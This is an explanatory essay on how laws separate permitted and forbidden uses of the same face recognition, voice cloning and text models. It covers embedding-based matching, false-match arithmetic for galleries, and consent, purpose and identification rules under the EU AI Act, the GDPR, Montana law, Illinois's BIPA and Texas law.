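# Legal lines between identical AI capabilities: consent, purpose and open weights

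## One model, lawful and unlawful uses

Laws on artificial intelligence often permit one use of a model and forbid another use of the same model. A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it uses a face recognition model, which turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers. The same model, connected to a camera in a pair of glasses, can help identify a passing stranger without retraining. Likewise, a cloned voice can read an audiobook for a narrator who licensed it, or beg a parent for bail money in a scam call. A chatbot can help a hotel guest review a real stay, or write a review of a stay that never happened. Legislators and courts that want to allow the audiobook and forbid the scam call have to base the distinction on some fact outside the model.

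In June 2026 WIRED reported that the companion app for Meta's smart glasses, which was on more than 50 million phones, contained an unreleased system for naming passers-by. The system, NameTag, would have turned faces the glasses captured into numerical signatures and compared them with a database. Meta never switched it on for customers, and removed the code a day after the report. According to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026), the code had been in the app since January, while Meta was saying publicly that it had made no final decision about face recognition.

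Meta had also tried out software from Rank One Computing, a Denver company that earns roughly 80 percent of its revenue from government clients. For WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses*, reporters obtained a Rank One licence tied to a test version of the same app. The US Marshals Service uses Rank One's software to confirm the identity of prisoners in transport without taking their fingerprints. Police departments also use the company's algorithms, in tools they buy from other vendors.

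### How two faces become a match

The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, divides facial recognition into three steps. The software first detects a face in a picture. It then extracts the face's features and condenses them into a mathematical representation called a template. Finally, it compares that template with one or more stored templates and produces a similarity score for each comparison.

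In modern systems a neural network produces the template, and engineers call the result an embedding. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, described an influential version built at Google. Their network takes a photograph and returns 128 numbers, which work like coordinates: each photograph becomes a point in a space with 128 dimensions. None of the numbers has to stand for anything a person could name, such as the width of a nose. Only the distances between points carry meaning, and training shapes those distances. The network sees photographs in threes: an anchor $a$, another picture $p$ of the same person, and a picture $n$ of somebody else. Training adjusts the network until

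$$\|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 + \alpha < \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2$$

where $f$ is the network and $\alpha$ is a safety margin, 0.2 in FaceNet. In words, the two pictures of one person must lie closer together than the pictures of two different people, with some room to spare. Schroff and colleagues trained on 100 to 200 million face images of about 8 million people and then tested the network on people it had never seen. It still told them apart. A model of this sort contains no list of names, and it can compare any two faces in the world without knowing who either of them belongs to.

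Someone still has to decide how close two embeddings must be to count as a match. On FaceNet's scale, the squared distance runs from 0, for identical embeddings, to 4. The FaceNet paper shows a sample of difficult pairs, with odd lighting and turned heads, and a threshold of 1.1 classifies all of them correctly. Many systems instead use a similarity score $s$, which rises as the distance falls. For embeddings of this kind, the squared distance equals $2-2s$, so a squared distance of 1.1 is a similarity of 0.45. *ScoreShield* (2026), a paper on publishing such scores without revealing private data, points out that the two measures always rank pairs in the same order.

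The match threshold is the similarity score above which a system treats two embeddings as the same person. If it is high, a phone sometimes refuses its owner, and lowering it raises the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that wrongly score above the threshold. According to *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026), the ideal value varies with the matching software, the conditions of use and the people in front of the camera, so operators have to set it for each deployment. The operator, rather than the model, therefore makes a choice that affects who gets misidentified.

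To unlock a phone, the system performs one-to-one verification: it computes a single score between the face at the camera and the owner's stored template, then checks it against the threshold. To name a passer-by, it performs one-to-many identification, computing a score against every template in a gallery, a reference database of many people, and looking at the highest. Each added template creates another chance of a false match. The system may name the best candidate, report no match, or give an investigator a ranked list of lookalikes to review. The network does exactly the same work in each case until the comparison. Researchers take this for granted. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) runs identification and verification tests on one set of embeddings, some from networks built for faces and some from general-purpose image models.

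### Voices and text

Speaker verification does for voices what FaceNet does for faces, and it turned out to be most of what a voice cloner needs. In *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a network at Google on 36 million short utterances from 18,000 speakers. They trained it only for verification, to place recordings of the same speaker close together and recordings of different speakers far apart. They then froze this network, the speaker encoder, and fed its embeddings into a speech generator along with the text to be spoken. The generator produced a spectrogram, a map of the sound's frequencies over time, which another network turned into audio. Although the encoder had not been trained to help make speech, its embedding determined whose voice the generator used. The system could imitate a new speaker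 from a few seconds of audio, with no transcript and no change to the model's parameters.

Early voice clones were rough. On a scale from 1 to 5, listeners gave 3.28 for similarity when the system imitated speakers who were not in its training data. Two real recordings of one person scored 4.67, and recordings of two different people of the same gender scored 2.25. Jia and colleagues hoped the system would let people who had lost their voice speak naturally again. They also warned that it could be used to impersonate people without their consent, but took some comfort in having verified that its output was easy to tell from real speech.

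In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-TTS, a speech model that can clone a voice from a speaker embedding alone. Listeners heard a real recording and a clone speaking the same words, and had to pick the real one. They picked the clone in 35.6 percent of rounds, where guessing would give 50. The panel was only three people judging meeting recordings, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The gap between Qwen3-TTS and the other open systems in the test is harder to dismiss, since none of those fooled the listeners more than 9 percent of the time. An off-the-shelf detector of synthetic speech also did poorly on meeting recordings, flagging 1 percent of the embedding-only clones as fake and 17 percent of the genuine clips.

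Voice cloning and speaker verification no longer always use the same network. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a speaker encoder that the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained together with the generator. But the two fields still borrow from each other. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) connected the trained Qwen encoder to a model that generates video with sound. With one new layer and a fairly short round of further training, that model could clone voices. They graded the clones by how strongly three speaker-verification networks matched them to the real speakers. By this test, a good clone is one that a verifier takes for the real person, so a better verifier also gives developers of cloning systems a better target. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*,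 list accessibility tools and virtual assistants among the products built on such systems. They also describe how a British energy company lost 243,000 dollars in 2019 to a caller using an artificial copy of the voice of its parent company's chief executive.

A language model uses the same procedure to write true and false text. It computes how likely each possible next fragment is, given the words so far, picks one, adds it and repeats. If asked for a friendly review of a hotel with a good breakfast, it will write one, and the same words can be an honest review or a fake one depending on whether the person who posts them ever ate there. Developers train models to refuse some requests, which helps when a request reveals its purpose, but a request for a fake review can look the same as a request for a real one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues more generally that how harmful an output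 is may depend almost entirely on circumstances that nobody can see while developing the model. Its examples are copywriting, which a company may want for internal messages and a propagandist for disinformation, and an edited picture of a person, which may be an art project or harassment depending on whether that person agreed.

### What each use needs besides the model

Face identification requires a gallery of images to search, but the matching algorithm can be sold without one. The American company Clearview AI had been selling face search to police forces, with a database that it said held more than 20 billion facial images. In 2022 it began to license the same algorithm to private firms for checking identities with the customer's consent, for instance at airport desks or before a large payment. The commercial version, which Gizmodo described as an apparent one-to-one check, did not include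 the database. Clearview said that only government users would have access to it.

The hard part of building a face gallery is collecting the photographs and attaching names to them, not storing the templates. FaceNet needs 128 bytes per face. At that size, the maximum of 10 million templates under Meta's licence from Rank One would fill about 1.3 gigabytes, and 20 billion would fill about 2.6 terabytes, which fits on many single hard disks. Smart glasses could make the collecting easier, because the wearer gathers faces by walking around. According to the summary of the code in Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature*, NameTag could capture faces and later notify the wearer when one of them reappeared. Recognising a face for the second time does not identify the person unless the wearer or a database supplies the name.

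The Qwen Team advertises that Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice from three seconds of speech, and most people have left that much on a voicemail greeting or in a video online. One of the model's cloning modes also needs a transcript of the recording and is sensitive to errors in it. Baroudi and colleagues found that one wrong word in a three-word transcript made about 65 percent of the outputs suspiciously long, usually a sign of repeated or invented words. The embedding-only mode needs no transcript, so a cloner can use it without knowing what the target said.

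Text generation needs a sentence or two of instruction, which the user makes up on the spot.

These differences will matter more once anyone can have the model itself. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request or close an account. A model has open weights when its developer publishes its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run or alter it independently. The Qwen Team released Qwen3-TTS this way. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a legal paper, observes that after such a release any user can change the model's built-in safeguards, on purpose or by accident. A regulator who can no longer do much about the model may still be able to act against a gallery, since somebody has to assemble it, store it and, if it is a business, find customers for it. A three-second clip gives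 a regulator much less to act against, and a typed instruction almost nothing.

### The parts of a legal line

A rule that treats two uses of one model differently must specify the fact that distinguishes them, the person it binds and the consequence. Careless drafting of that fact causes problems. A law that restricted "facial recognition" without qualification would cover the phone as well as the glasses, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how it defines the term with this in mind. The term has no agreed meaning. Some definitions cover only verification and identification, while others include guessing a person's age or emotions.

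A law may apply to the user, who makes the fake call or posts the fake review. It may apply to the deployer, which the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines as anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for purely personal use. It may also apply to the provider, the Act's name for whoever puts the system on the market, or to the host, a platform that stores or runs models uploaded by others. Even laws on the same technology differ in whom they cover. In the United States, 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions had laws specifically on face recognition by December 2025, according to the Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), and some of these restrict government bodies in general while others restrict only the police.

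A legal rule has to depend on facts that the person it binds can know. The user knows whether a narrator agreed to a voice clone, and the provider usually does not. The provider knows what it built, what it advertised and which safeguards it left out. A host, which distributes the model, knows less than either. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a study of such platforms, found that their moderators can most easily check a model's intended use as the uploader describes it. Finding out how people actually use the model requires expensive monitoring outside the platform. A rule that held hosts responsible for their users' consent forms would require them to police something they never see, while a rule that bound only users would leave the authorities pursuing them one at a time.

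Breaking the rule may lead to a fine, damages, a prison sentence, or an order to delete data or withdraw a product. The type of consequence affects who is likely to enforce the rule, since damages give victims a reason to sue, while fines depend on an authority with enough staff. The consequence may also not affect the model itself. Clearview launched its consent-based product in the same month that it settled a case in an Illinois court, and the company said the settlement confirmed that it could keep selling products that comply with the state's privacy law.

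The lines that legislators and courts have drawn between uses of face, voice and text models fall into five kinds:

- Some depend on how a system compares faces or voices, and treat a check against one claimed identity more leniently than a search through a gallery.
- Some depend on consent, that is, on whether the person whose face or voice goes into the system agreed to it.
- Some depend on purpose, so that a police force and a shop running the same search on the same software can come under different rules.
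- Some depend on deception, and apply when people take a generated text or voice for something it is not, such as an invented review for a customer's own.
- Some reach the tool itself, and bind those who make or distribute it because of what they designed or advertised it for, or because of misuse they could have foreseen and did not prevent.

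## One-to-one or one-to-many: how a face or voice is compared

Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, the system that unlocks its phones by face. At that rate, a stranger who picks up someone else's phone has almost no chance of unlocking it by luck. If a security firm ran an equally accurate model at the same threshold against a gallery of a million people, more than half of its searches for people not in the gallery would return a false match. This difference in error is the simplest argument for treating verification more leniently than identification, but it explains only part of what the laws say.

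### How false matches add up

Let $f$ be the false match rate and $N$ the number of people in the gallery, and assume that the person at the camera is not one of them. Each comparison comes out right with probability $1-f$. If the comparisons are independent, all $N$ of them come out right with probability $(1-f)^N$, and the chance of at least one false match is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^N$$

As long as $Nf$ is much smaller than 1, $P$ is close to $Nf$, so a gallery ten times as large brings ten times the risk. With $f$ at one in a million:

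| People in the gallery | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 12,000,000 | over 99.99% |

An operator can compensate by raising the threshold, but the system will then miss more true matches. To keep the risk of a false match at 0.1 percent when searching a gallery of 12 million people, the false match rate per comparison has to fall to about one in 12 billion.

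A larger crowd multiplies the comparisons just as a larger gallery does. If 100,000 people walk past a camera linked to a watchlist of 50, the system makes 5 million comparisons and raises about 5 false alerts. Each passer-by has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of being falsely flagged. But if two people on the list were in the crowd and the system caught both, five of its seven alerts would still be wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software from around the world. In his talk *Face Recognition* (2026), NIST scientist Patrick Grother worked through a similar case for a casino. A list of 500 known cheats and 10,000 visitors a day also gives 5 false alerts a day.

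### Why real systems depart from the formula

The formula uses a single false match rate for everybody, but real rates differ between groups of people. In 2019 NIST reported on tests of nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million pictures. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* page, the accuracy of most of them varied widely across demographic groups. False match rates were higher for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and the very young. Grother gives figures for a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics, at one fixed threshold with a nominal false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. It falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 with one another about once in 16,000 comparisons, and Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72.

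These differences carry over into searches. In Grother's worked example, a gallery holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The algorithm confuses two members of the smaller group once in 100,000 comparisons and two members of the larger group once in 10 million, and it never confuses people across the groups. A search for someone from the smaller group then produces $20{,}000 \times 10^{-5} = 0.2$ false matches on average, and a search for someone from the larger group produces $80{,}000 \times 10^{-7} = 0.008$. If the operator searches for 1,000 people from each, the smaller group suffers 200 of the 208 false matches. In general, the expected number is

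$$p^{T} F g$$

where $p$ counts the people searched for in each group, $g$ counts the people from each group in the gallery, and $F$ is the table of false match rates between groups. The developer is responsible for $F$, but the operator chooses $p$ and $g$.

Errors also come in clusters, contrary to the assumption of independence, because all the comparisons in a search share one picture. A picture that is very blurry or only a few dozen pixels wide can resemble many faces in the gallery at once. Suppose that one picture in a hundred has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and the rest never match falsely. The average is still one in a million. Against a gallery of 100,000, the bad pictures falsely match somebody almost every time, so 1 percent of searches go wrong instead of 9.5 percent. The average number of false matches does not change, because averages add up whether or not the events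 are independent. For the same reason, the estimate of 5 false alerts in the crowd is still correct, provided that the rate of one in a million applies to pictures taken in the street.

Relatives cause another kind of cluster. Apple warns that the risk of a false match with Face ID is higher for twins, for siblings who look alike and for children under 13. A gallery that covers a whole population contains many twins. In the United States in 2022, about 3.2 percent of newborns were twins, triplets or other multiples.

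Some search algorithms hardly follow the formula. Grother notes that their false positive rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. An algorithm can achieve this by adjusting its scores to the gallery it is searching, which has the same effect as an operator raising the threshold.

### How accurate current systems are

NIST measures verification by fixing the false match rate, usually at one in a million, and counting how many genuine pairs an algorithm then wrongly rejects. The test includes more than 350 algorithms. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a report on the March 2026 results, Iris ID's algorithm ranked 112th on pairs of border photographs, rejecting 1.08 percent of the genuine ones.

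For identification, NIST fixes the quantity $P$ above, the share of searches that return anyone when the person is not in the gallery, and counts how often the software misses people who are there. In July 2024 the trade publication ID Tech, in *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), reported a miss rate of 0.15 percent for the Japanese company NEC, with $P$ held at 0.1 percent. Accuracy has improved since. In August 2026 the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had ranked first in most of NIST's identification tests, including a search of 12 million people. It said its errors in one of the tests, which matches border photographs to visa photographs, had fallen by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry.

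Grother enrolled a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with a high score, even when the search picture showed his face in full profile. He concludes that a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the gallery, the stored photograph is not too old, and the picture is unmanipulated and of reasonable quality. Children are an exception. Among people enrolled as young teenagers and searched for ten years later, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5 percent of the women and 22.3 percent of the men.

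Grother's figures on false positives are less reassuring. In one comparison, NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that about 1 in 500 searches for Eastern European women returned a false match. At its threshold, one algorithm returned a false match in about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women.

All these figures assume a threshold. Police investigators often don't use one and instead ask for a fixed number of candidates, say eight, whatever their scores. If the person in the picture is not in the gallery, such a search returns eight wrong people every time, and only the investigator who reviews the list can prevent a mistake. Grother rates people as far worse than software at comparing strangers' faces, so the investigator's review is less reliable than the software's comparison. The talk names two men, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, whom police arrested after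 searches wrongly pointed to them.

### The line in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's definitions of verification and identification largely follow the technical ones. They cover all biometric data, which is data about the body or behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. Verification must use data that the person provided earlier. The Act separately defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, using a reference database.

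Verification falls outside the strict rules because the legislators expected it to have only a minor impact on fundamental rights, compared with systems that may process the biometric data of many people who take no active part. They gave this reason in Recital 17, part of the Act's preamble, and did not mention error rates there. The recital also extends the exclusion to systems that confirm someone's identity solely to give access to a service, a device or a building.

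The strictest rule bans the police from using remote biometric identification in real time in places open to the public. The Act allows exceptions for three purposes: searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and finding suspects in serious crimes that the Act lists. Even then the police need a national law that allows the use, and approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German telecoms and energy network regulator, which now has duties under the AI Act, explains the ban in *Prohibited practices*: live identification affects many people at once, may make them feel constantly watched and may deter them from gathering, and it leaves little time to check a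 result before somebody acts on it. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers only use, so selling such a system does not in itself breach it.

"Real time" includes short delays, because the legislators did not want the police to escape the ban by waiting a few minutes. If the comparison comes after a significant delay, as when police search last week's video, the Act calls it "post" identification and permits it under conditions. European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil rights groups, objected to this distinction during negotiations on the Act. Biometric Update's *Defining remote biometric identification technically and legally* summarises EDRi's argument that identification after the event interferes with people's rights just as much and can do more harm. EDRi unsuccessfully sought a ban on both, for companies as well as the police.

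The Act classifies other uses of remote biometric identification as high-risk, whoever the user is and whether or not the place is public. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system and make human oversight possible, and deployers also have duties. Police generally need authorisation from a court or a comparable authority to search recorded material for a particular suspect, but not for a first attempt to identify an unknown suspect.

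These high-risk duties don't bind anyone yet. The EU had set them to start in August 2026, but heise's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a private company that identifies passers-by mainly has to comply with data protection law.

### The Commission's examples

In May 2026 the European Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) and asked for comments. The guidelines were still a draft in mid-June, when the law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), described them as the main guide available, though not legally binding. The part on biometrics, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), works through several dozen cases, which the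 Commission also lists on its website for the Act.

Two of the examples are set in a stadium, such as a football ground. In one, a camera at the entrance compares everyone who comes in with a blacklist of people the stadium has banned. In the other, cameras on the walls and ceilings record the match, and after an incident somebody compares faces from the recording with a database to find the offenders. The Commission classes the search of the recording as remote biometric identification. It classes the entrance check as not remote, because visitors have to step in front of the system to get in.

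This is the wrong way round if judged by the number of comparisons. Suppose 60,000 people enter, the blacklist has 1,000 names and the false match rate is one in a million. The entrance system makes 60 million comparisons and wrongly stops about 60 people. Searching the same list for one offender after an incident takes 1,000 comparisons, with a 0.1 percent chance of a false match.

Other examples follow the same pattern:

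| Use | Compared with | Remote biometric identification? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone | The owner's template | No |
| Automated border gate | The photograph in the traveller's passport | No |
| The same gate, which also searches a criminal database | The passport and the database | Yes |
| Entrance to a power plant | Everyone allowed to enter | No |
| Photograph that police take in custody | A police database | No |
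| Video from transport hubs, searched for one fugitive's way of walking | The fugitive's stored profile | Yes |

The power plant checks each worker against a whole gallery, a check the Commission calls "one-to-many". The search for the fugitive compares each passer-by with a single stored profile, so each comparison is one-to-one. The Commission notes that a reference database may hold just one person's data. EDRi made a similar point in 2023, when it suggested calling remote identification "many-to-many" because a search for one person still scans everyone who goes by.

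Active involvement is a better guide to what worried the legislators. A worker at the gate of a power plant knows that a check is taking place. If the system gets it wrong, the worker finds out immediately and can show a badge to a guard. Someone who walks under a ceiling camera does not know whether a search has taken place, against which list, or with what result, and so has no chance to object. An entrance system also checks only the people who come to the entrance, while a network of street cameras can be used to track a whole town. Low error rates do not remove this concern, because a more accurate system would be better at tracking people.

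According to the Commission, people are actively involved only if they take part, for example by deliberately presenting themselves to a sensor positioned to encourage this. Notice alone is not enough, so biometric ticket gates in a metro station qualify but a ceiling camera with a sign under it does not.

However, active involvement does not require consent. In the custody example, an arrested person who has no choice about the photograph still counts as actively involved. The Commission also describes a public event in a fenced-off city square, where the authorities compare every visitor with a watchlist of terrorism suspects. The system is not remote if notices announce the check and visitors have to stand in a marked zone facing the camera. If the authorities searched the same crowd for the same suspects from a camera on a lamp post, they would be using a remote system. Operators can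 therefore avoid the high-risk class by moving the camera to the gate.

The Commission's treatment of the border gate is hard to reconcile with its treatment of the fenced event. Travellers step up to the gate as deliberately as visitors step into the marked zone, yet the Commission classes the gate as remote identification once it also searches a criminal database. One possible explanation is that travellers knowingly take part in a passport check but don't know about the search, while the event's visitors have been told what the camera is for. The Commission does not give this explanation, though it would be useful to add it to the final text. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the guidelines as showing that the Commission wants to assess components that jointly influence a decision as one system, and the gate is an example. A provider therefore cannot avoid the classification by presenting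 the passport check and the search as separate products.

The same test applies to voices. A system that verifies a bank customer's voice over the phone before giving access to an account falls outside the high-risk class. Software that searches a database of voiceprints for the speaker in a recording is high-risk if the speaker plays no active part. The Commission treats the analysis of an asylum seeker's dialect as a separate case because it aims to establish a region of origin rather than an identity, although other parts of the Act may cover it.

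Software that tracks a suspect across cameras by clothing, such as a red scarf, uses no biometric data, so it is not biometric identification. The Commission also excludes software that groups the faces in video from one crime scene, as long as nobody compares them with an outside database. Meta's unreleased NameTag feature, however, seems to meet all the conditions, since passers-by would do nothing but walk past and the Commission does not require identification to produce a legal name.

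### Montana's line between known and unknown people

Montana's 2023 law on government use of face recognition separates identification from verification by whether the person is already known. The amended bill, the Montana Legislature's *Facial Recognition for Government Use Act*, defines facial identification as comparing an unknown person's face with a database to try to find out who they are. It defines facial verification as comparing a known person's face with a government document or an image database. A one-to-many comparison can therefore count as verification if the person is already known.

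State and local agencies may use verification if they publish a written policy, obtain the person's written consent and offer another way to get the service. The police may use identification to investigate serious crimes if they have a warrant based on probable cause that the unknown person committed the crime, witnessed it or was its victim. They need a court order to find a missing person or identify a dead one. In an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety, they may search first and obtain the warrant within 24 hours. The police may not search with a sketch or rely on a match alone for probable cause.

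Montana bans the police and all other state and local agencies outright from continuous facial surveillance, which means the general monitoring of public places, or of other people's image collections, by matching faces against a list prepared in advance. The ban covers both live and recorded video, which the EU treats differently. Agencies also may not use verification, or the data it yields, to assist such surveillance.

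Montana's definition of identification excludes systems that guard a particular place against unauthorised entry, so it probably wouldn't cover a state-owned stadium's blacklist check. That check also falls outside the EU's high-risk class. For the stadium recordings, the outcome in Montana depends on how the police proceed. They need a warrant if they take one suspect's face from the video and search a database for it. If they run every face in the crowd against a list, with no particular suspect in mind, this counts as continuous surveillance. The EU would put both searches in its high-risk class.

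Montana's law applies to public bodies and the companies that supply them, but not to a private stadium. The EU's high-risk class includes the stadium but exempts more of what the police do at a gate or in custody than Montana's law does.

### Rules on the gallery

Legislators can also regulate the gallery itself. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or from security cameras. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, scraping is untargeted when the tool gathers faces indiscriminately rather than looking for particular people or groups. The agency says the ban can apply even if the database is temporary, is spread over many machines or also serves other purposes, and even if the scraper obeyed websites' instructions to automated visitors. It adds that people who post selfies on social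 media do not thereby agree to their inclusion in a face recognition database.

The ban targets the way Clearview AI built its collection. It applies to the tool that does the collecting, and it is less clear whether it covers someone who only searches a scraped collection. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that identifies a person by comparing a picture with pictures taken from the internet and indexed in a database, which suggests that the Commission does not regard every search of internet pictures as banned. It also warns that a high-risk classification does not make a use lawful, and data protection law may well forbid it.

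Galleries that people join voluntarily raise the separate question of who holds the templates. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's national data protection authorities, considered it in Opinion 11/2024, of May 2024, which the French authority had requested. The opinion covers face recognition used to speed willing passengers through airport security, baggage drop and boarding. The Board compared several designs under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and found that two could be compatible with it in principle. In one, the template stays on the passenger's own device. In the other, the airport stores the template in encrypted form and only the passenger has the key. The Board rejected designs in which the airport operator, or an airline using cloud storage, controls both the templates and the keys, because a breach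 would expose many people and the operator could achieve the same purpose less intrusively. It added that airports should not introduce biometric checks where the rules do not require a check of passengers' identity documents.

The passengers in all these designs had agreed to take part and walked up to a camera, so they are actively involved under the AI Act's test. The Board nevertheless treated the designs differently, because a person who hands over a template has no control over how it is used later. Unlike a password, a face cannot be changed after a leak. The holder of a central gallery can also run searches that nobody had in mind at enrolment, whereas a template on a phone is of no use without its owner.

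The Commission has taken up the same idea in its guidelines on the AI Act. It counts a check as verification if the template is on a phone, a passport or an identity card, or in a central database to which only the individual holds the key. In November 2025 it went further and proposed changing the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The GDPR generally prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The proposal would add an exception for processing that is necessary to confirm a person's identity, provided that the biometric data, or the means needed for the check, are under that person's sole control. An organisation would still need an ordinary legal basis, as it does for any personal data. The change takes effect only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopt it.

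If they do, the two EU laws will classify the Commission's examples differently. A border gate that reads a passport chip and a boarding gate that reads a template from a passenger's phone could both rely on the new exception. The power plant could not if it keeps its workers' templates on its own server, although the AI Act treats its entrance as harmless. The stadium's blacklist would fit the exception even less, because the people on it do not control their templates and would presumably prefer not to be recognised. The stadium would need another ground in data protection law for a check that the AI Act does not class as high-risk.

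## Consent to be recognised

Under the AI Act, a person can count as actively involved in a face check without having agreed to it. The GDPR is stricter and requires an organisation that relies on consent to be able to show that the person knew how their face would be used and could have refused. Illinois, Texas and Colorado also make consent the main condition for companies that recognise people by their bodies, but they define it more loosely, so a signed consent that is valid in Illinois can be invalid in Sweden.

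### What a valid consent requires

Article 9 of the GDPR lists ten exceptions to its ban on using biometric data to identify people. The first is the person's explicit consent to one or more specified purposes. Most of the others depend on a special situation or a separate law, so a business that wants to recognise its customers by face usually needs their explicit consent.

A gym that wants to open its turnstile by face recognition must ask each member for consent before it computes a template of their face, and a parent answers for a young child. In a request separate from the rest of the membership contract, the gym must identify itself, explain that it will process biometric data and why, and tell the member that they can withdraw consent. The member must then agree expressly, for example by signing under a clear sentence. Silence, or walking past a notice, is not enough. The gym bears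 the burden of proof, so it needs a record of who agreed to what. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has fined two Barcelona gyms that controlled entry with fingerprints and face recognition, according to apd.cat's *160,000 euros* (2026).

Each purpose needs its own consent. A gym member who agrees to be recognised at the turnstile has not agreed to let the gym's software supplier use their face to improve its product. The AEPD applied this rule in March 2026 to Yoti, a British company whose app lets people prove their identity or age. The penalty included €200,000 for invalid consent to research and development, according to PPC Land's *Spain fines Yoti €950,000 over biometric data and consent failures*. Yoti has appealed.

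The member must also be free to refuse. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2020), the European Data Protection Board treats consent as invalid if the person has no real choice, feels compelled, or will suffer for refusing. This draws on Recital 43 of the GDPR (DPO Centre, *Recital 43*), under which consent should not serve as a legal ground where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides, particularly if one is a public authority.

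The member may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The gym must then stop recognising the member and delete the template, unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. Checks made before the withdrawal remain lawful.

### Illinois: a written release and a right to sue

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008, ten years before the GDPR took effect. Before a private company collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what specific purpose and for how long, and obtain a written release. The release can be signed electronically, and an employer may make signing it a condition of employment. The act contains no general right to withdraw. The company must publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once the purpose is fulfilled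 or within three years of its last contact with the person, whichever comes first.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act became important because people can enforce it themselves. Anyone whose rights a company violates may sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs need not show any harm beyond the violation, so they can sue a company simply for failing to get their written consent.

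In 2023 the same court held, in *Cothron v. White Castle*, that a company violates the act with every scan, not only the first. A worker who clocks in and out by fingerprint 250 days a year is scanned 500 times, which could mean up to 500,000 dollars a year in damages, although the court noted that judges could award less. In response, the legislature amended the act in August 2024. According to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds that BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, which reduces the 500,000 dollars in this example to 1,000.

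The amendment did not settle whether its limit applied to lawsuits already under way. On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that it does. *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (Duffy, Ortiz and Moore, 2026) explains that the court regarded the amendment as procedural rather than substantive because it changed what plaintiffs can recover but not companies' duties. Illinois courts are not bound by a federal court's reading of a state statute, so they could still rule differently. Companies must still obtain a release before the first scan, as they have had to since 2008.

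### Texas and Colorado

Texas's *Business and Commerce Code* requires anyone who captures a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose to inform the person first and obtain their consent. Neither the notice nor the consent has to be in writing, and only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to 25,000 dollars per violation. In 2025 the legislature addressed the collection of pictures from the web by companies like Clearview AI. Since 1 January 2026, a picture of someone online does not by itself count as notice or consent unless that person made it public.

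The exception could be large. The law firm Alston & Bird reads it as freeing companies from notice and consent whenever people published the images themselves. A narrower reading is possible, because the clause only specifies when an online picture cannot count as consent, without providing that pictures people publish themselves always do.

Even on the generous reading, a company that collects pictures in bulk cannot tell from a picture alone who made it public. If a wedding guest posts a photograph of six people, at most one of them has made it public, and the company would have to recognise each person to find out whether it was allowed to recognise them. The statute also exempts many security uses, as well as the training of AI models unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual.

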